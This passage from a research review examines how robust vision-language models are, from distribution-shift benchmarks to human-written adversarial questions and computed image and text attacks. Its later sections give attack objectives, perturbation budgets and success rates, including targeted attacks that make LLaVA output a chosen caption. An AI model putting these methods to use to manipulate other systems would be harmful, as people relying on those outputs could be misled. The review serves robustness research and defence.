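UNITER had advantages too. It is a transformer, while most of its rivals are older designs, and its pretraining data came partly from COCO, which VQA also draws on. Li and colleagues report no scores for UNITER without image-text pretraining, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

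A higher score does not always mean that a model handles the shift better. On GQA-OOD, UNITER-base beats the competing model by 0.7 points overall, by 1.0 on questions with common answers and by 0.5 on those with rare answers. Its lead is larger on common answers, so it depends on them at least as much as the competing model does.

### Removing objects from photographs

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) made the two benchmarks of edited images in *Towards Causal VQA*. For IV-VQA ("invariant"), they used an image generator to erase an object that neither the question nor the answer mentions, so the answer should stay the same. For CV-VQA ("covariant"), they erased one of the objects the question asks the model to count, so the answer should fall by one. The scores give the percentage of edited images on which the model's answer did not stay the same (IV-VQA) or did not fall by one (CV-VQA).

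The edits revealed some odd associations. In one example, models recognised a kitchen only after the researchers removed a bowl, which the models had apparently learned to associate with bathrooms. But some failures may be due to flawed edits. Three people checked a sample of 4,960 edited images on which at least one model had changed its answer, and all three agreed that the expected answer was still right for 91% of them.

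Compared with the original results for task-specific models, pretraining brought no visible benefit on IV-VQA. SNMN, a task-specific model that breaks a question into smaller steps, changed only 6.52% of its answers, slightly fewer than any version of UNITER in the study by Li and colleagues, including the adversarially trained ones. SAAA, a task-specific model with attention, changed 7.85% on the full test set, though it was more accurate than SNMN on the original images. The figure of 7.53% for SAAA comes from a stricter subset of the images.

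The results on CV-VQA are very different. All three task-specific models that Agarwal and colleagues tested failed on more than 78% of the edited images, against 41% for UNITER-base. Part of the gap comes from better counting, since the published breakdowns imply that UNITER-base counted correctly in about 76% of the original images and SAAA in at most 53%. But UNITER-base was also more robust to the edits. Among the images each model had originally counted correctly, UNITER-base gave a wrong answer after the edit in about 31% of cases, and SAAA in at least 59%. This is the largest gain in the whole comparison, though again the two models differ in architecture as well as pretraining.

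### LXMERT against BAN

In *Fine-tuning vs From Scratch*, Jensen and Plank (2022) avoided the problem of changing comparison models by using the same two throughout: LXMERT, a pretrained transformer from 2019, and BAN, a task-specific attention model from 2018. They trained both on VQA v2 and then tested them on other datasets without further training.

| Test | LXMERT | BAN |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 (ordinary questions) | 71.96 | 66.27 |
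| VQA-Rephrasings | 68.64 | 61.43 |
| VQA-Introspect | 76.90 | 70.05 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | 49.51 | 51.63 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | 46.61 | 52.39 |

LXMERT beat BAN by 5.7 points on ordinary questions and by 7.2 on reworded ones, so most of its advantage on reworded questions reflects its higher overall accuracy. However, it was more consistent, answering all four versions of a question correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for BAN.

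Even this modest benefit is doubtful, because LXMERT's pretraining included VQA questions with their answers. According to Li and colleagues, some of these came from the VQA v2 validation set, which is also the source of the original questions in VQA-Rephrasings. LXMERT may therefore have learned the answers to those questions during pretraining. In Li and colleagues' tests, LXMERT beat UNITER-base by 2.6 points on VQA-Rephrasings despite scoring 0.4 points lower on ordinary VQA questions, and they attribute its strength on VQA-Rephrasings to this exposure.

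BAN's wins on logic are not very impressive either, since these are yes/no questions and guessing would score about 50%. On questions with a single logical operation, LXMERT was very slightly ahead on both datasets. With several operations, it fell to 42% on Compose and 43% on Supplement, while BAN scored 46% and 52%. Both models tended to answer "no", LXMERT more strongly, but the answer to questions joined by "or" is more often "yes". Jensen and Plank could not explain this preference, because the training data were balanced between the two answers. Many of the questions are also unnatural, such as "Are not trees visible?" The result shows that a pretrained model can fail badly on a new form of question, but it is weak evidence that the task-specific model reasons well.

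### The same architecture with and without image-text pairs

Chen and colleagues trained UNITER's architecture with and without image-text pairs, but reported only its accuracy on ordinary test data. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of experiment under distribution shift with two other transformers, ViLBERT and ALBEF. ViLBERT takes its image regions from an object detector, as UNITER does, while ALBEF works directly on small patches of the image. The pretrained version of ViLBERT was trained on 3 million image-text pairs, and those of ALBEF on 4 or 14 million. The versions without these pairs still started from BERT, so the experiment measures what the pairs add to text pretraining.

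The researchers trained each model on one of four datasets (VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz) and tested it on all four. The datasets differ because different people collected the questions for different purposes. Such differences are closer to those found in real use than changes designed to expose a particular weakness.

On every dataset, models trained on a different dataset scored at least 5.3 points lower than the same models trained on that dataset. Some errors came from changes in wording. ViLBERT had trained on VQA v2 questions such as "What is … sitting on?", and its accuracy on questions with the answer "chair" fell from 48% to 38% on GQA, where the usual form is "What kind of furniture is …?" After training on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered that a skateboarder with no protective gear was wearing a helmet.

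Pretraining on image-text pairs helped in almost all combinations. Each architecture gained most on an unfamiliar dataset, but gains on unfamiliar datasets were not always larger than gains on familiar ones. For example, pretraining improved ViLBERT's accuracy on VQA v2 more when the model had trained on VQA v2 than when it had trained on some of the other datasets. Pretraining ALBEF on 14 million pairs instead of 4 million made little further difference. These results are good evidence that pretraining raises accuracy under distribution shift, but much weaker evidence that it reduces the drop in accuracy that the shift causes.

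VizWiz was the hardest test, and pretraining helped least on it. Its photographs come from blind and partially sighted people who had questions about what was in front of them. Many are blurred, badly lit or miss the object, and 28% of the questions have no answer for such reasons. Another 21% require reading text. In some cases, models trained on VizWiz did better without image-text pretraining. VizWiz is the only one of the four datasets that comes from real use, so the small benefit there matters more than the larger benefits on the other three.

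Some of the loss on VizWiz is unrelated to image understanding, because models that pick from the common answers in VQA v2 often don't have the right answer on their list. Even with perfect choices, such a model could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz. But all of these models scored at least 21 points below their maximum possible scores, and a gap remained even on questions whose answers were on the list. Versions of ALBEF that generate their answers usually lost less under shift than versions that choose from a list.

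Strict automatic scoring also exaggerates the losses. It marks "on table" as wrong if the annotators wrote "table". When people judged the answers instead, accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points, usually more on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. This narrowed the gap between the two but did not close it.

### Shifted answers again

Agrawal and colleagues also tested their models and CF-VQA on VQA-CP. CF-VQA is a task-specific method designed to stop models from guessing the answer from the question, and it uses neither a transformer nor image-text pretraining. The published table gives it 53.6% on VQA v2 and 63.5% on VQA-CP, but both the table and the text report the 9.9-point difference as a drop. The two figures are almost certainly swapped, so the table here reverses them.

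| Model | Image-text pairs | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-VQA | none | 63.5 | 53.6 | 9.9 |
| ALBEF, choosing from a list | none | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| ALBEF, choosing from a list | 14 million | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| ALBEF, generating answers | none | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| ALBEF, generating answers | 4 million | 71.0 | 49.2 | 21.8 |
| ALBEF, generating answers | 14 million | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |

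Every transformer in the study lost about 22 points or more. Pretraining slightly reduced the drop for the version of ALBEF that generates answers, slightly increased it for the version that chooses from a list, and made almost no difference for ViLBERT. CF-VQA beat all of these transformers on VQA-CP, although it was less accurate than the pretrained models on ordinary questions. It did so without extra training pairs like MUTANT's, so MUTANT's extra data alone can't explain UNITER's weak result on this benchmark.

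But CF-VQA was made for this kind of shift. Agrawal and colleagues warn that methods that exploit knowledge of how a test was built make progress look greater than it is, and Li and colleagues cite work in which random answers beat the best methods on some types of VQA-CP question. CF-VQA's result shows that a targeted remedy can do more than pretraining against a known bias, but not that task-specific models cope better with unforeseen shifts.

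Agrawal and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it exposes a model to more varied data. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because image-text pairs add new images and new language at once. Similarly, CLIP's resistance to distribution shift could come from the variety of its training pairs or from learning from text instead of labels. Telling these apart would require varying the data and the training method separately. Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues did this in *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, with seven pretraining datasets and three methods (labels, image-text pairs and images alone), but they measured how well the models learn new tasks, not how well they withstand a shift.

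### Multimodal language models

ViLBERT and ALBEF are old and small by current standards, and Agrawal and colleagues noted at the time that models pretrained on billions of pairs might behave differently. Recent tests of multimodal language models generally include no task-specific model for comparison, but they can show whether larger pretrained models still have the problem.

Small sideways shifts of an image could still change pretrained models' answers in 2025. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. Its answer changed from "yes" to "no" when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. They also tested sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels on NaturalBench, a set of seemingly simple questions about photographs, though they ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on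 only its first 560 images. At least one of these shifts changed the answer for 17% of images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 24% with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 19% with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Any single shift changed only 6 to 8% of these models' answers. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest open model tested, was among the steadiest, with at least one shift changing its answer for 11% of images.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every rewording of a question about two thirds of the time. Unstable answers are more likely to be wrong. The model was right on 89% of the questions where neither rewording nor a change to the image affected its answer, compared with 79% of all questions. Consistency seems lower when models can answer more freely. In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 scored only 49 out of 100 on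 a measure of whether its answers to reworded questions had the same meaning.

Many tests change either the image or the question, as Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues noted in *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), but a user may well send a blurred photograph with a misspelt question. In *M³-Test* (2026), Wan and Wang tried 400 combinations of image and text changes on each of 1,500 questions. The models they tested included Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 changes to the image or the text alone. The two Qwen models still failed on 26 to 29% of these under at least one combination. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" with either slight blur or a few confused characters, but answered "brown" with both.

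Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, which is on average at most two or three of the 400 tests per question. Even a reliable model will fail some of so many tests, but about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran the same inputs again, so they are not just random noise. Among questions that passed all 25 of the most severe combinations, 11 to 14% failed under some milder combination.

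Training after pretraining also affects how models handle altered images. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports tests on geometry diagrams redrawn with a different structure. Fine-tuning on worked examples with images made answers less consistent across versions of a diagram, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made them more consistent. The fine-tuned models did about as well as others on public benchmarks, so their benchmark accuracy did not reveal the difference in consistency.

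## Questions written by people to make the models fail

Tests such as VQA-Rephrasings and IV-VQA each make one fixed kind of change to every question. In 2021, two research teams instead let people question a model, see its answers and keep trying until they found a mistake.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called AVQA in *Adversarial VQA*. Three of the four authors had also written the 2020 comparison of UNITER with task-specific models. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called AdVQA in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*. People wrote AVQA's questions to make pretrained models fail and AdVQA's to make a model without image-text pretraining fail, so the two datasets are more informative together than either is alone.

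### How the questions were collected

AdVQA's crowd workers see a photograph, type a question about it and immediately get the model's answer. One photograph shows a cat wearing a tie. Three models that Sheng and colleagues use as examples correctly answer "no" when asked whether the cat looks happy, but when asked how many cartoon drawings are on the tie, they answer 1, 1 and 2 instead of 4.

If the model answered correctly, the worker tried another question. AVQA workers had five tries per image. AdVQA workers continued until they succeeded or had tried at least ten questions, though they could skip an image after three failed attempts.

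Workers might claim success too readily, so other people check their work. For AdVQA, two more workers judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third worker settled disagreements. Ten people then answered each remaining question, so AdVQA can use the original VQA dataset's scoring rule. AVQA combined checking and answering by having nine other workers answer each question and say how confident they were. The researchers then removed questions with few confident answers and no agreement.

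AVQA also had three rounds. After each round, the researchers retrained the models on the questions collected so far, and workers attacked the new versions in the next round. For each question, the system picked LXMERT, UNITER-base or UNITER-large at random so that the dataset would not just reflect one model's quirks. AdVQA workers always attacked the same copy of MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge. MoViE+MCAN's image features, like BUTD's, come from training on ImageNet and Visual Genome.

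Both teams found it easy to fool the models. AVQA workers needed 1.6 tries per image on average, and AdVQA workers needed about five. The two projects used different images, and AVQA stopped workers after five tries, so we can't conclude from these averages that pretrained models are easier to fool. The share of all submitted questions confirmed as genuine failures was almost the same, at 38.1% for AVQA and 37.7% for AdVQA.

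### Pretrained models lose their lead

Li, Lei and colleagues compared the three pretrained models with BUTD on AVQA. All four had trained on the same VQA v2 and Visual Genome questions, but not on AVQA.

| Model | Image-text pretraining | VQA v2 | AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | no | 67.60 | 19.71 |
| UNITER-base | yes | 72.70 | 18.81 |
| UNITER-large | yes | 73.82 | 20.55 |
| LXMERT | yes | 72.31 | 19.31 |

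The pretrained models lead by about five to six points on ordinary questions but have essentially no lead on AVQA. Many AVQA photographs come from Conceptual Captions, a web collection that was part of UNITER's pretraining data, so UNITER may even have been trained on some of them.

Sheng and colleagues tested a wider range of models:

| Model | Image-text pretraining | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
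| MoViE+MCAN, the attacked copy | no | 73.56 | 10.33 |
| MoViE+MCAN, a fresh copy | no | 71.36 | 26.64 |
| MMBT | no | 58.00 | 26.70 |
| UniT | no | 64.36 | 28.15 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | no | 67.66 | 33.52 |
| VisualBERT | yes | 70.37 | 28.70 |
| ViLBERT | yes | 69.42 | 27.36 |
| UNITER-large | yes | 73.57 | 26.94 |
| Humans | | 80.78 | 91.18 |

People agree with one another more on AdVQA than on VQA v2, so trick questions or ambiguous wording can't explain the models' low scores.

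In both tables, the models differ in architecture as well as pretraining. Neither team tested the same architecture with and without pretraining on image-text pairs, which Agrawal and colleagues later did in their tests of distribution shift.

### What it costs a model to be the one attacked

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both fail on the same 200 questions, and each fails on another 100 that the other gets right. If workers attack A and keep only its 300 failures, A scores 0% on the resulting test and B scores 33%. If they attack B instead, B scores 0% and A scores 33%.

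AdVQA comes close to this experiment. The two copies of MoViE+MCAN, which differ only in their random starting values, score about two points apart on ordinary questions and 16 points apart on AdVQA. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the workers had partly learned the weaknesses of the copy they attacked. The gap could also have arisen because the researchers used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of every other model, which was impossible for the attacked copy. That copy scores above zero because some of the ten people who supplied reference answers happened to agree with it. On a sample of test questions where all ten gave the same answer, its accuracy was 0.1%.

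AVQA shows signs of the same effect. Workers in the last round wrote questions to fool models that had already trained on questions from the first two rounds. On the last round's questions, these models scored 1.4 to 2.7 points lower than versions never trained on AVQA. The extra training had clearly helped on the earlier rounds, so the lower scores are hard to explain unless the last round's questions were selected against these particular models.

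The AVQA comparison is therefore unfair to the pretrained models, because the questions were selected to fool them rather than BUTD. A defender of pretraining could reasonably argue that UNITER and LXMERT are more robust than BUTD and that the selection of questions hides this.

In AdVQA, however, the selection of questions should favour the pretrained models. The questions were written to fool a copy of MoViE+MCAN, not the pretrained models, and any weakness that the newly trained copy shares with the attacked one should lower its score. The pretrained models still score only 25 to 29, while the models without image-text pretraining score 27 to 28, excluding M4C, which can read text in images. A large advantage from pretraining should have appeared in this second design even if selection had hidden it in the first.

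AdVQA and AVQA could easily fail to detect a small advantage, because scores on both are so close to guessing. On AdVQA, BERT scores 26.9 without the image, and always giving the most common answer for each type of question scores 27.4. On AVQA, UNITER-base does about as well with the image blanked out as with it. MMBT scores 13 points lower than the fresh copy of MoViE+MCAN on ordinary questions but is level with it on AdVQA, so AdVQA can fail to detect even large differences in ability.

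On AdVQA's yes/no questions, always answering "no" scores 62%, higher than the 53 to 57% scored by models that use both image and question. On questions that call for neither a yes or no nor a number, a fixed answer scores only 9.3%, compared with 14.6% for the fresh MoViE+MCAN, 16.7% for ViLBERT and 17.7% for VisualBERT. Image-text pretraining may add two or three points on these questions, though the difference in architecture could also explain the gap.

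Pretrained models also gained slightly more than BUTD from training on adversarial questions. When Li, Lei and colleagues added the AVQA training questions, BUTD's score rose by 3.1 points and the pretrained models' scores rose by 4.2 to 5.3, which gave them a lead of one to two points. Part of the gain may have come from retraining itself, because it produced new copies of the models and workers had written the questions to fool the old ones. Even with the added training questions, none of these four models reached 25 on the AVQA test questions.

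### Counting, reading and reasoning

Li, Lei and colleagues sorted 300 AVQA questions from each round by the skills they require, with some questions falling into several categories. Almost 30% involve counting and 15% involve reading text in the image. About 21% require working out how things relate to one another, and another 21% require common sense, such as judging whether a body of water surrounded by mountains is more likely to be a lake or an ocean. Some questions concern objects that are small (19%) or partly hidden (15%).

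These percentages measure how often workers asked each type of question, not how often the models failed on it. But workers could see which questions made a model fail, and they changed what they asked accordingly. Between the first and last rounds, counting questions rose from 23% to 35% of the sample, and questions about relations rose from 8% to 28%.

AdVQA offers more direct evidence about reading text in images. M4C, which receives that text from a separate recognition system, scored higher on AdVQA than any other model tested, although several others beat it on ordinary questions. Its lead was largest on questions whose answers are neither numbers nor yes or no. Adding text recognition improved accuracy on AdVQA more than pretraining on millions of image-text pairs did.

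Other remedies made little difference. VILLA, a version of UNITER trained on perturbed inputs, was less than a point better than UNITER-base on AVQA when both had trained only on ordinary questions, and no better on AdVQA. A technique that reduces reliance on common answers helps BUTD on VQA-CP, but it slightly lowered accuracy on AVQA for both BUTD and UNITER-base. The object detector was not the cause of the low scores either, since ClipBERT, a pretrained model that does not use BUTD-style image regions, scored 21.2 on AVQA.

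### Newer models and easier questions

Newer benchmarks of this kind, like the recent tests of distribution shift, include no task-specific models, so they show only whether pretrained models still fail on such questions.

*NaturalBench* (2024) replaces most of the human effort with software. It searched for pairs of similar photographs whose captions CLIP and another pretrained model, BLIP-2, matched to the wrong image. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, and two people checked each answer. A typical question is "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" Each test item pairs two images with two questions, and a model earns a point only if it answers both questions correctly for both images. Random guessing would earn 6.3% of the points, and always answering "yes" would earn none.

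| | Single answers correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 14.8 |

A good part of the low scores comes from models repeating one answer, rather than from missing skills. The researchers also tested the models by taking the probabilities each gave to the two possible answers and moving the cut-off between them, separately for each test item, so that the model had to give each answer twice. GPT-4o's score rose from 40.5% to 75.6% and LLaVA-1.5's from 14.4% to 49.7%. This adjustment makes the task easier, since guessing would now succeed one time in six, and it relies on knowing how the test was built. Even so, the models had often ranked the combinations correctly but still answered "yes" to both images.

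Selection is milder here than in AVQA, because nobody picked questions that a particular question-answering model had failed. There is still some selection, because LLaVA-1.5 and many other models in the comparison use a CLIP image encoder, so photographs that confuse CLIP may be especially hard for them.

More recent models can also be highly accurate but inconsistent. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026), InternVL-3.0 was 93% accurate on a test with COCO images, but its answers scored only 0.56 out of 1 for logical consistency.

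*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 text and image questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new questions in May and June 2026 and kept those that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person. Each question belongs to a family of four, and the other three change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

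The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with just over 92%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Independent errors alone could produce a drop of about this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

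The contrast with 2021 is still enormous. Part of it comes from how the questions were selected. One error by any of five models is a much easier condition to meet than a confirmed failure by the model under attack, and the leading models are newer than the five used for screening. But the leading models also no longer fail at counting in general, as the older models did. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial questions, people correctly answered 71% of the questions that involve counting nearby objects or judging what is near, compared with 86% for GPT-6 Astra and 81% for Claude Fable 5.1, though people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

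Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. Longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

### Attacks or hard questions?

AVQA and AdVQA are adversarial tests only for the models that people attacked when writing the questions, just as ImageNet Adversarial is adversarial only for the one classifier that all its photographs had fooled. For other models, such as BUTD on AVQA or UNITER on AdVQA, they are closer to ordinary test sets with unusually hard questions.

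These two kinds of failure need different remedies. A model fooled by changes to a few pixel values can already answer the question about the unaltered photograph. A model that can't read text in images will fail on "What brand is the tv?" whether or not anyone intended it to fail, and M4C's result suggests that teaching it to read would fix the problem.

A comparison by Li, Lei and colleagues supports the missing-skill explanation for the 2021 models. They used automatic attacks to reword existing VQA questions. Rephrasing whole sentences lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 63.0%, while swapping words for synonyms lowered it only to 67.8%. Some rewordings changed the correct answer, so the real drops may be even smaller. The workers lowered accuracy much more because they could ask for something new, such as a count of half-hidden objects.

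Missing skills can't explain all of these failures, however. The two copies of MoViE+MCAN presumably had much the same skills, yet one did far worse on questions chosen to defeat it. In Humanity's First Exam, the five best models succeeded at least once in every family of questions. They therefore lack the ability in few cases, if any, but they don't apply it consistently. An attacker with enough tries could exploit this inconsistency, but the exam measures how often it causes failures when there is no attacker.

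Rankings on such tests also depend on which models were used to filter the questions, and researchers do not always report this. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a new test of visual perception, excluded questions that were already too easy for models. Its makers acknowledge that they have not named these models, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking includes any of them.

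## Computed attacks on images and text

For AVQA and AdVQA, crowd workers wrote new questions that models answered incorrectly. A computed attack instead slightly changes an image or a sentence in a way that would not change a person's answer.

### Two task-specific models

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked two of the best VQA models of the time to find out whether attention or a modular design gives any protection. Neither model had large-scale image-text pretraining, and both use attention, as BUTD does. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, runs every question through the same network, while N2NMN assembles a new network from small modules for each question.

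Their attack is white-box and targeted: the attacker picks a wrong answer in advance and alters the image until the model gives that answer. The altered image *x′* should make the following sum as small as possible:

$$L(x', y_t) \;+\; \lambda_1 \, [y_p \neq y_t]\,\big(\tau - L(x', y_p)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \max\big(0,\; d(x', x) - B + \kappa\big)$$

The loss *L*(*x′*, *y*) is low when the model gives answer *y* a high probability, so the first term falls as the target *y<sub>t</sub>* becomes more likely. The second term applies only while the model still ranks some other answer *y<sub>p</sub>* first, and it lowers that answer's probability. The constant τ keeps this term from going negative. The third term grows quickly once the distance *d* between the two images exceeds the budget *B* less a small margin κ. Below that threshold it is zero, so the attacker gains nothing by making the change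 smaller.

The budget limits the root-mean-square change over all pixel values to 20 on the 0–255 scale. This is a loose limit, since a cap of 8/255 per pixel value would keep the root-mean-square change to at most 8. But the altered images used less than half of the budget on average, and Xu and colleagues found them hard to tell from the originals.

| Target answers | Cases | Success, MCB | Success, N2NMN |
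|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong, picked by hand | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| From random question-answer pairs, on five images | 30,000 | 94.7–95.2% | 94.3–96.2% |
| Nonsensical for the question | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

The hand-picked cases are the most informative because both models had answered these questions correctly before the attack. Afterwards, they nearly always gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7. The 30,000 random cases are harder to interpret because they combine questions with unrelated images. One common pair is "Is it raining?" with the target "no", which the models would answer for many unaltered photographs anyway. However, the scoring was strict and counted "left" as a failed attack when the target was "to left".

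The success of an attack depended on whether the answer fitted the question, and hardly at all on the photograph. When Xu and colleagues tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 images each, nine pairs worked on every image and the tenth worked on none. No attack could make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?", although the attack left its top answer, "yes", with a probability of only 4%. The models had learned which answers go with which questions, and the attack could not easily make them give an answer that didn't fit. N2NMN relies on the wording of the question more than MCB does, and it was slightly harder to attack. Learning which answers fit gives poor protection, however, since an attacker who wants to mislead someone will choose a plausible answer.

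Attention did not protect the models, because the attack redirected it. In one example, both models attended to a stop sign to answer a question about it. After the attack, they attended to a nearby street sign instead and answered that it was a one-way sign.

### Changing the image and the text together

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, attacked the pretrained models ALBEF, TCL (which is similar to ALBEF) and CLIP. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one token in the text. The tasks included image-text retrieval, in which the model finds the caption for an image or the image for a caption, and visual entailment, in which it decides whether a sentence follows from an image. They did not include VQA.

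Attacking both the image and the text can be less effective than attacking the image alone. In one of the paper's examples, a change to the image alone moves ALBEF's prediction from "entailment" to "contradiction", but adding a separately chosen change to the sentence makes the attack fail.

The reason is that ALBEF combines image and text into one vector, and each change moves this vector in some direction. Suppose that each change alone would move it by a distance of 1, and that the two directions differ by an angle β. Together they move it by 2 cos(β/2). At 60° the total is 1.73, so the changes reinforce each other. At 120° it is 1, so the second change adds nothing. At 150° it is 0.52, about half of what either change would do alone. Zhang and colleagues measured these angles for separately chosen changes and found them spread from 0° to 180°.

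Their method, Co-Attack, makes the changes one after the other. It starts with the text, because words are discrete and harder to optimize. It then computes the image change with the altered text *t′* already in place, maximizing

$$L\big(E(x', t'),\, E(x, t')\big) \;+\; \alpha\, L\big(E(x', t'),\, E(x, t)\big)$$

where *E* is the combined vector, *x* and *t* are the original image and text, and *L* here measures how far apart two vectors are. The first term moves the vector away from where the text change alone had put it. The second, which counts three times as much in their experiments, moves it away from the original pair, so an image change that undoes the text change scores badly. With this method most of the angles fell below 90°. CLIP has no combined vector, so for CLIP the attack moves the image's vector away from both its original position and the vector of the altered text.

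The table gives success rates in percent. For retrieval, they refer to finding the right caption first among those of the Flickr30K test set.

| Attack | ALBEF, entailment | TCL, entailment | ALBEF, retrieval | CLIP, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 77.3 | 72.5 | 66.1 | 56.2 |
| Image and text, chosen separately | 70.6 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 64.0 |
| Co-Attack | 79.3 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 73.8 |

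On entailment, changing both inputs separately did worse than changing the image alone, which fits the explanation that the two changes can cancel each other out. This does not always happen, since changing both inputs always beat changing one in the same paper's experiments that attacked the model's internal vectors instead of its final answer. Coordinating the changes also helps much more against some models than others. It added almost 18 points to the attack on CLIP but only two to the image-only attack on ALBEF's entailment answers, so the image is clearly ALBEF's more vulnerable input.

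How a pretrained model combines image and text seems to have little effect on its robustness. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference between ALBEF and a version of CLIP with the same type of image encoder. *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models* (2024) reports no significant difference on VQA between models that process image and text in one stream, such as UNITER, and models that use two streams.

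The experiments are too different for these success rates, compared with the 94 to 100% that Xu and colleagues achieved, to show that pretrained models resist attacks better. Xu and colleagues had a much larger budget and used up to 1,000 updates per image, while Zhang and colleagues used ten. The tasks also differed, as did the goals, since one attack had to produce a particular answer and the other could produce any wrong one.

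### CLIP and multimodal language models without a defence

Stronger attacks reduce CLIP's accuracy to almost zero. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP as a zero-shot classifier on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, with 1,000 attacked images from each. The large version of CLIP that many multimodal language models use classifies 74.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. With changes of up to 2/255, its accuracy was 0.0% on 13 of the 14 datasets and 0.1% on the other. With changes of up to 1/255, one level on the 0–255 scale, a smaller version's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 0.0% on ImageNet and from 64.1% to 0.3% on average over the other datasets.

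*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each value, with a similar result. CLIP's average accuracy over several datasets dropped from 70.3% to 4.0% when the square root of the sum of squared changes was limited to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has CLIP's usual 224 × 224 pixels, spreading this change evenly alters each value by about a third of one level.

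Many multimodal language models contain CLIP and have the same weakness. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo on 500 images per task. Both models use the large CLIP encoder without further training but connect it to different language models. The caption scores are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The VQA scores are accuracies in percent.

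| Model and task | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQA v2 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions about text in images | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, COCO captions | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQA v2 | 48.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, questions about text in images | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An attacker can also choose the caption. Schlarmann and colleagues picked six sentences and tried to make LLaVA-1.5 produce each one, word for word, for 25 images. All 150 attempts succeeded with changes of 2/255, which are invisible. For a photograph of a yellow and blue train, the model produced advice to sell stocks because markets were crashing.

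A larger language model does not remove the vulnerability to attack. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) compared LLaVA models that used the same CLIP encoder but had language models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. Under their strongest attack, at 8/255, the larger model scored higher on VQA v2 (33.6% against 26.7%) but lower on COCO captions (7.0 against 12.5). They suspect that the attack ruins the encoder's output, leaving even a better language model with little usable information about the image.

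### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy under attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 27 or 34%, even though they allowed changes twice as large. The models are not exactly the same, but allowing larger changes can only help the attacker, so most of the difference probably comes from the attacks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that accuracy under attack depended heavily on which attack they used. They ran three attacks of increasing strength on a LLaVA-style model with a CLIP encoder, using the same perturbation budget each time. The model answered 73.9% of unaltered VQA v2 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 57.9% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, to 31.7% under 100 steps of PGD, and to 27.6% under Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD.

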